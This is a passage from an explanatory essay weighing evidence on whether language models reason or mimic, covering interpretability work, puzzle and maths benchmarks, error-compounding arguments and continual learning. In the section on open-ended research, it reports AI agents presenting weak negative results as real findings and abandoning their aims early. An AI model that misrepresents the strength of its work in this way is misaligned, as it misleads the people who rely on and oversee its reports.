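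The Othello and gravity results may differ because the tasks require different things. The legal moves in Othello depend directly on where the discs are, so it is hard to predict them without tracking the board. A network can predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve of its orbit, without working out the force. Johannes Kepler's description of the planets' elliptical paths was a real discovery, even though Isaac Newton didn't explain them until decades later. A network that fails to find Newton's law may therefore still have learned more than surface statistics.

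Predicting orbits without learning the law behind them has a practical drawback. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits but are little help with a falling apple, whereas Newton's law covers both. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model. The orbit network was not a chatbot and had not been trained on physics books, so the study is evidence about learning by prediction, not about what a model such as Claude knows about gravity.

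### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a place where a model keeps the ideas it is working with. They borrowed the concept of a workspace from neuroscience, where one theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

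To find such a workspace, they measured how a slight change in activity at one layer alters what the model is likely to write, now or later. If *h* is the activity, the calculation for layer ℓ is

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*)

taken over all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a particular piece of activity by *J*ℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens name the concepts that the activity makes the model ready to mention, even if it never does. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

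When Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's activity and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both larger models. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, at successively deeper layers.

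The experiments also show that the model uses these concepts for some tasks but not others. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network evidently represented the passage's language in more than one form and used different forms for different tasks.

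The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest concepts at every position across a band of layers. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice exam questions and find answers in a passage. At the heaviest setting, it failed almost all the questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse. Its performance on school-level mathematics fell far less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

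The researchers estimate that the workspace holds about 25 active concepts at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activity. They admit that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, can't show how concepts relate to one another, and sometimes lists words that make no sense to them. Swaps also worked less well when the researchers tested one concept in many roles. For example, exchanging France for China should change the answers about capital, language and continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

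### What happened when others checked

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports that he and two junior researchers repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6, an openly available model with 27 billion weights. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He is less sure about its finer properties.

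In the replication, the multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model. His most useful criticism is that a model may answer questions with a hidden middle step without taking that step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general sense of "French" with a sense of "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying France. Swapping France for another country would then work only because France and Paris overlap inside the network.

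In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Nanda's test of Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects his questions were too easy, but his result means the evidence for real two-step reasoning is stronger for Claude than for language models generally.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clearer failure. Its author, a self-described beginner, compared the lens with an older, simpler tool on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. The older tool recovered the model's next token better at all 11 layers of the smaller version and 22 of the 23 layers of the larger one. This is weak evidence against the workspace, because the author tried no swaps and the older tool is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. More checks should follow now that Lin and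 Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, have made the lens available for 12 models.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, also reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they welcome the parallels but point out that the brain keeps a thought going with loops of activity that the network largely lacks. Gurnee's team take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their experiments don't depend on the answer.

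### How much is algorithm and how much is shortcut?

The claim that language models only retrieve stored answers is wrong as a general account. A lookup table would have no intermediate step, such as Texas, to replace with California, and no planned rhyme to suppress. Models do store a great deal, including facts about Dallas and a table of final digits, but they also combine what they have stored to answer altered questions correctly. The claim that they rely only on surface statistics is wrong in the same cases, though it may be right about others. It is hard to divide models into those that reason and those that take shortcuts, because one model did both while producing a single word in answer to the Dallas question.

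Nobody knows how much of what a model does is sophisticated reasoning and how much is crude association. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even for those prompts, their diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. On the unexplained prompts, the model could be using more sophisticated reasoning, or a mass of crude associations too messy to trace. These studies also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

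Mixing general methods with rules of thumb probably makes a model's reliability uneven. A general method should work on an unfamiliar problem, but a rule of thumb may fail with no outward sign, because the model can write an equally confident answer and a textbook explanation either way. Researchers can sometimes find out afterwards which one a model used, but Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't yet predict whether a model will use its workspace for a given task.

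## Do test results show mimicry or general ability?

LLMs train on much of the public internet, where many test questions appear with their answers, so a high score can reflect either ability or recall. To distinguish them, testers can alter published problems, write new ones and keep them secret, or use unsolved problems.

A right answer to such a problem is good evidence of ability, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may lack the method, or it may know the method and slip in applying it, as people do in long division. Much of the argument over test results is about which explanation is correct.

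### Altered school problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 ways. They then tested 25 models. Twenty-one scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training text. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The drop from originals to variants was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested.

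The researchers, most of them at Apple, also made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In the hardest version, the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and any bill over $10 gets a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18. The models' scores fell by more with each clause the researchers added.

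The best-known question from Mirzadeh and colleagues includes an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65%, and most models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. The kiwi mistake does look like a shortcut, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. But the models tested were from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about whether later ones take the same shortcut.

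### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, several of the same researchers published a more ambitious study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became a standard reference for sceptics. They used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

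To free the largest disk, the player first has to move all the smaller ones to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the smaller ones have to go back on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the smallest number of moves for *N* disks, then

*M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

which gives 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same at every size, so someone who has mastered it needs only more patience for a taller stack.

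The researchers had models write out every move and checked the moves with a simulator, making 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved five disks, but its accuracy, like that of the other reasoning models, began to fall sharply at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also wrote less reasoning, although it was well below its token limit. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the full solution method and they only had to follow it.

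In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said this confirmed an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He thought it embarrassing that the models failed a puzzle Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. He admitted that many people get eight disks wrong, but argued that we build computers to be more reliable than people at long, tedious problems, and that an AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. That is a reasonable demand of an AGI, but failing to meet it isn't evidence of mimicry, since we don't call people mimics when they get eight disks wrong.

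### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus largely wrote, arguing that the models had run into limits of the test. At about ten tokens a move, twelve disks need around 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could write. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

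Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. This did not change their main result, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes eleven moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it contains an illegal move at move 40.

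He also asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself. But a correct program is better evidence of a general method than a list of moves, because the program works for any number of disks. It is still weak evidence of originality, since programs for this puzzle are common online.

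### Small errors or failed reasoning?

A small, steady error rate can make a model's success rate collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets longer. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time. It will solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), and the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in about 8% (0.99²⁵⁵). These results would make the model look able to reason about five disks but not eight, even though it is equally accurate on each move and the longer puzzle only has more moves to get wrong.

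Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real models badly, because an error in one place is related to errors in others. They assume instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the length of a task until they push the model to a wrong token. If *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a noise rate and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, their formula for accuracy becomes, when *q* is 2,

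accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²))

With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200, so it stays near-perfect for a long stretch and then falls steeply. They tested three reasoning models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results very well but failed completely in one case. They offer the formula as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses.

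Accumulated slips don't fully explain the Apple study's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models rarely encountered them in training. That would support the mimicry claim. Lawsen argues instead that Hanoi requires almost no thought at each move, whereas harder planning puzzles require a search among many options. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because River Crossing, which requires more search, is probably also rarer on the web.

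### How newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi, to models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy again dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size. They take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they think real reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also point out that small errors compound over a long solution and produce a sharp collapse, which undermines that inference.

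A better test uses puzzles that cannot be on the web. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generated random rules that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Each rule is a list of terms. A term is "on" when certain positions in the string all hold a one, and the output is one if an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, and has to name the next term. It must work out the effect of every known term on every example, cancel those effects, and find which three of twelve positions explain what remains. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right less than half a percent of the time.

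| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models couldn't have remembered any of these rules, so the right answers show that they had a method that works on new cases. Without tools, they couldn't carry it out hundreds of times in a row. Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing a program helps two smaller models even when nothing runs it. They left a working program in view, prevented it from running and allowed three revisions, and both models stayed below 1%. Marcus wrote in 2025 that LLMs can at best make up for their weaknesses by writing code, and that even this isn't reliable, but a year later it was reliable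 on this task.

The sceptics have a stronger case on counting. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model could count up to 89 items when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Someone who can count to 89 doesn't lose the ability when the punctuation changes, so the model can't be using one general procedure for both. Among 77 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, turning it on typically left the limit unchanged while using 224 times as many tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100 with the last digit correct, which resembles how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of a sum separately from its final digit.

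### New problems: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher who favours a different architecture, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the testers keep some puzzles private. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

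The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Models at first scored in the low single digits, and Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released that March, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them, but the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

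OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran it in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the text the model works from, which matters when a game is too long for the model to process all at once. Only the lower score is comparable with the 30% and the 0.5%, but the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do with OpenAI's own features, and so to how capable a deployed agent might be.

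Looking up answers can't explain either score, since the testers had kept the games private. Practice may explain part of the rise, because a company can train its models on many similar games. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, a person who practises a kind of game and then wins unfamiliar examples of it has learned a general skill, if a narrow one. The record is also strong evidence against any claim that LLMs can't get past a given year's failures.

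### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of new research-level maths problems, whose answers are known to mathematicians. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also funded the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems. The corrections and OpenAI's involvement don't come close to explaining the rise, but OpenAI's involvement is a reason to look for evidence that no company could have seen beforehand.

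Solving unsolved problems can be evidence of more than mimicry, if the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the public list of Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This literature search was useful, but it didn't show that GPT-5 could solve the problems itself.

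OpenAI made much bigger claims a year later. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite this claim as a sign that LLMs can reason beyond their training data, although their own test found a sharp limit. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. These proofs leave little doubt except about whether the formal statement matches the result it is meant to express. OpenAI (2026) warns in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the other results could contain errors, and mathematicians will need to check them.

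If a modest share of the new results hold up, the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people have written is false for mathematics. A model may assemble a new proof from familiar techniques, but most mathematicians do that too. It is less clear how far the success extends. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards unusually well, and LeCun already makes an exception for it. OpenAI's list of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed.

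### Faulty tests and unreliable work

Software has automatic checks too, but some of the scores there are suspect. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies long used to advertise their models. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that an OpenAI audit found leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, a score on this benchmark is weak evidence of either recall or ability. A model that passes a faulty test may even have memorized the one solution the test accepts.

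Average scores also hide how often a model fails. The non-profit METR rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. In November 2025, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but only about 27 minutes for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Even 80% is poor for work that nobody checks, since the model would complete five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time. But the 80% figure is rising. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that it doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes in a little over fourteen months.

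The strongest recent evidence for the sceptics comes from research tasks that a program can't mark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

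The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed hypotheses close to those of the original authors, which they couldn't have looked up. But they showed poor judgement, testing their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presenting weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts through dozens of rounds, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and never fundamentally changed their approach.

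Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first agent's software is a less likely explanation. Stronger models have come out since. For mid-2026 models, though, the results are hard to explain as either mimicry or the work of a capable researcher, because the AI independently arrived at the hypotheses of an unpublished paper but answered every bad review with another caveat.

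### What people predicted

Sceptics have tended to be wrong when they named a specific task that LLMs would never manage. Bender and Koller, for example, doubted that they could do simple arithmetic. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were getting this right. His interview had put the answer into text by then, but models can also handle variations he didn't mention. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. He says he was criticising the idea that more pretraining alone would be enough, and much of the later progress did come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Even so, few readers of that title would have expected the results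 of 2026.

Enthusiasts have been most wrong when predicting when AGI would arrive. Simon, whose program had solved the Tower of Hanoi, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. When 2025 ended, AI agents still couldn't do many ordinary jobs unsupervised.

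Marcus's more cautious forecast, from June 2025, has not yet been settled. He expected LLMs to remain useful for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing, but thought models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

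## What do critics say text prediction can never supply?

Critics who name a task that LLMs will never manage risk being proved wrong within a year or two. A more general objection is that learning to predict text leaves out something that scale can't supply. LeCun argues that errors accumulate in long answers and that text contains too little information about the world. Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't go on learning, and Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that it can't invent a truly new idea.

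### Errors that pile up

The small error rate that ruins a long Tower of Hanoi solution could also ruin a long answer of any other kind, because an LLM predicts each token partly from those it has already written. Suppose every token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer off course, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is wholly right is then

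*P*(right) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 1,000, this comes to about 0.00004, or one answer in 23,000. LeCun has used this argument for years. In September 2025 he told a seminar in New York that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is right, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the model notices and repairs 95% of its errors, only one token in 2,000 does lasting damage, and the probability that a 1,000-token answer is correct rises sharply to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. But the probability still decays exponentially with length, falling below 1% at 10,000 tokens, because the errors that escape repair are never fixed.

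The decay disappears if the model can also correct earlier errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests treating the system as either on track or off track, with a probability *e* at each step of going off track and, once off, a probability *r* of getting back. In the long run it is on track a fraction *r* / (*e* + *r*) of the time. If *e* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.2, that is about 95%, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. Miranda proposes testing whether this formula or the decay formula better fits real systems that have an automatic checker, but reports no results yet.

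LLMs clearly recover from some errors. In a discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats long outputs more formally, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. That assumption suits a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, where one illegal move spoils the whole list, but not a proof where only the final version counts.

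As Raju and Netrapalli found, errors aren't independent either, which can make results worse than the formula predicts. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though letting models reason before answering reduced it.

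Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula is too pessimistic because only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context. Most of the rest follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. But concentrating the errors in a few places doesn't help by itself. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten serious errors on average, and they all fall on 90 key tokens, the chance of a flawless answer is about 0.00003, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly. Their argument works only if most errors are harmless, or if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. They think the number does grow more slowly, but they haven't measured it, and they call their account a synthesis of other people's findings.

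The formula therefore fails as a general law about LLMs. In 2026 LLMs produced long mathematical proofs that passed a program's check of every step, and that kind of checking makes errors repairable. The argument is more worrying for work that no program can check. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested went through dozens of rounds of review without fixing their basic mistakes.

Even where the formula holds, modest gains in accuracy let a model finish much longer tasks. A model with an error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693 steps.

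*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces the snowballing of errors to the way a model generates its answer, step by step, so the argument also applies to multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text) and systems trained by RL. RL may still help, because it trains a model on its own attempts, including those where it went wrong and recovered. Finished human writing contains few examples of anyone recovering from the kinds of mistake a model makes.

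### How much a toddler sees

LeCun's second argument compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the latest version in November 2026. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers roughly 2 megabytes a second:

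Text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a large language model is trained on roughly 100 terabytes of text, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A child takes in about the same amount of data by the age of four. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

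LeCun's earlier comparison of what a child sees with the text a model is trained on favoured the child far more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each and an optic nerve carrying 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child 50 times as much data. His new figures use a tenth of that rate and more text, which brings the two close to a tie. A tie can't show that there is too little text, so LeCun also has to claim that what a child sees contains something that text leaves out.

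Bytes are a poor measure of that. A baby who looks at a ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's reckoning, the same amount of data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, although one sentence could describe nearly everything in view. Fridman similarly objected that language is already highly compressed. LeCun answered that people don't write down what everybody knows, such as how objects behave when someone drops or pushes them. Fridman thought text would convey this knowledge anyway. If he knocked over a mug, someone would joke about it, and from a trillion such jokes a reader could work out that things fall and mugs break.

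Fridman has turned out to be right about much of this. A year later, chatbots had little trouble with the object on a moving table, LeCun's own example of something no text could teach. But knowing that a mug will break is different from knowing how hard to grip it. Nobody writes down the second kind of knowledge in detail, and it would be hard to put into words.

People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up to be lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. They also learn a lot about things they cannot perceive, such as which fruits are yellow, from what other people say. So the optic nerve's 100 terabytes can't be necessary for human-level intelligence. But blind children still touch, hear and move around, and LeCun puts the bandwidth of touch at about the same as that of vision, so their example doesn't show whether a mind could do without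 any senses at all.

LeCun also asks why a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours when no AI can. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but their systems needed far more practice than that. The teenager has also had 17 years of moving around among solid objects, which supports LeCun's view that early experience of the world makes new physical skills quick to learn. But an LLM's pretraining plays a similar role for written tasks, which is why a model can often learn a new one from a few examples in its prompt. The driving example shows a large gap in physical skill, but it doesn't show that a system needs physical experience to reason about law or software.

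This argument is the narrowest of the four because it applies only to pretraining on text alone, and leading models now take in images as well. In 2024 LeCun called the vision systems that developers had added to LLMs "hacks", because nobody had trained them on video to understand the physical world. He wants a different design because of how these models learn from what they see, an objection that has little to do with how many bytes the internet contains.

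### Learning on the job

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so it loses what it learns during a conversation unless software saves notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new memories. This memory loss could limit what an agent can do, since much of an employee's value comes from months of learning how a particular firm works. Patel expects AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories do, and the first reason he gives is that LLMs lack continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skills during use.

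Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) uses "continual learning" to mean more than remembering facts. He means the kind of learning that turns a 15-year-old into a world expert at 35, with concepts the teenager lacked. He argues that no set of notes could substitute for those 20 years, because the teenager wouldn't understand the notes.

Byrnes asks readers to imagine a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch, repeatedly adjusting its weights over a million rounds. A transformer is trained on all this play to predict the program's next move. Its developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may well copy a beginner or an expert, but to copy the process of getting better, it would have to work out, using only its temporary internal activity, what millions of adjustments would have done to a different network. Byrnes accepts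 that an imitator with unlimited computing power could manage this, but he thinks a real transformer can't, and that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn is to run it.

He thinks the same applies to an LLM imitating people. It can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field missing from its training text.

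One reader offered a counterexample, a study in which a model with fixed weights, trained to imitate another program's learning, improved at a task faster than that program had. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an enemy in a video game can then do it in five minutes, but has learned the trick without learning how to learn. As a stricter test, he proposed stopping the teacher while it was still mediocre and seeing whether the imitator went on to do better than anything it had been shown. The reader conceded that the graph he had relied on didn't show this.

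The argument so far concerns imitation, but today's LLMs also go through RL. They can also read very long documents and keep notes, so perhaps they can learn within their context without changing their weights. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment. Suppose we removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from an LLM's training text, then gave the trained model several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it would fail, because nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices, and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas each time it produces a token. At the next token it has to start again with the same weights and nearly the same text, which it still can't understand.

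Byrnes's critics point out that the model can write its conclusions down and read them back, as it does whenever it reasons in writing. RL could reward a model for writing explanations it can easily use later. Byrnes answers that such notes are only another textbook, and that existing textbooks already contain good explanations.

Byrnes's prediction could be tested by training a model with some knowledge deliberately left out of its data, if a laboratory were willing to pay for it, but nobody has run the experiment. Written reasoning does let models carry out long calculations, but those mostly use concepts learned in training, so they don't settle whether a model can use the same method to develop new concepts that build on one another.

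Changing the weights during use would avoid the problem, and researchers have made some progress. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of extra weights for an LLM almost instantly, where ordinary training would need many steps. Byrnes doesn't think this meets his definition.

An older worry was that a network forgets what it knew whenever it learns something new. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, this forgetting shrinks as models get larger, and it is much less severe in models that have already been through pretraining. Developers now train LLMs in several very different stages, which they couldn't do if forgetting were still crippling. The essay describes a possible recipe for continual learning, in which a model writes notes on its experience and retrieves them when they are useful,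 and its developers later train it to respond without the notes as it did with them. The cost of updating a large model often, or separately for each user, may be a bigger obstacle than any limit in principle. The recipe may also not be enough. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one more quickly, and LLMs still get less of this benefit than one would expect from their enormous training.

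The argument about layers applies to any transformer with fixed weights, including a multimodal one trained by RL. It doesn't apply to a system that keeps changing its weights, and it doesn't show how much new learning a given job requires. One critic suggests that AI research might require little new learning, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many unexplored ideas that use them. Byrnes warns against taking the argument as proof that LLMs can't reach superintelligence, although he believes they can't.

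### Inventing a new idea

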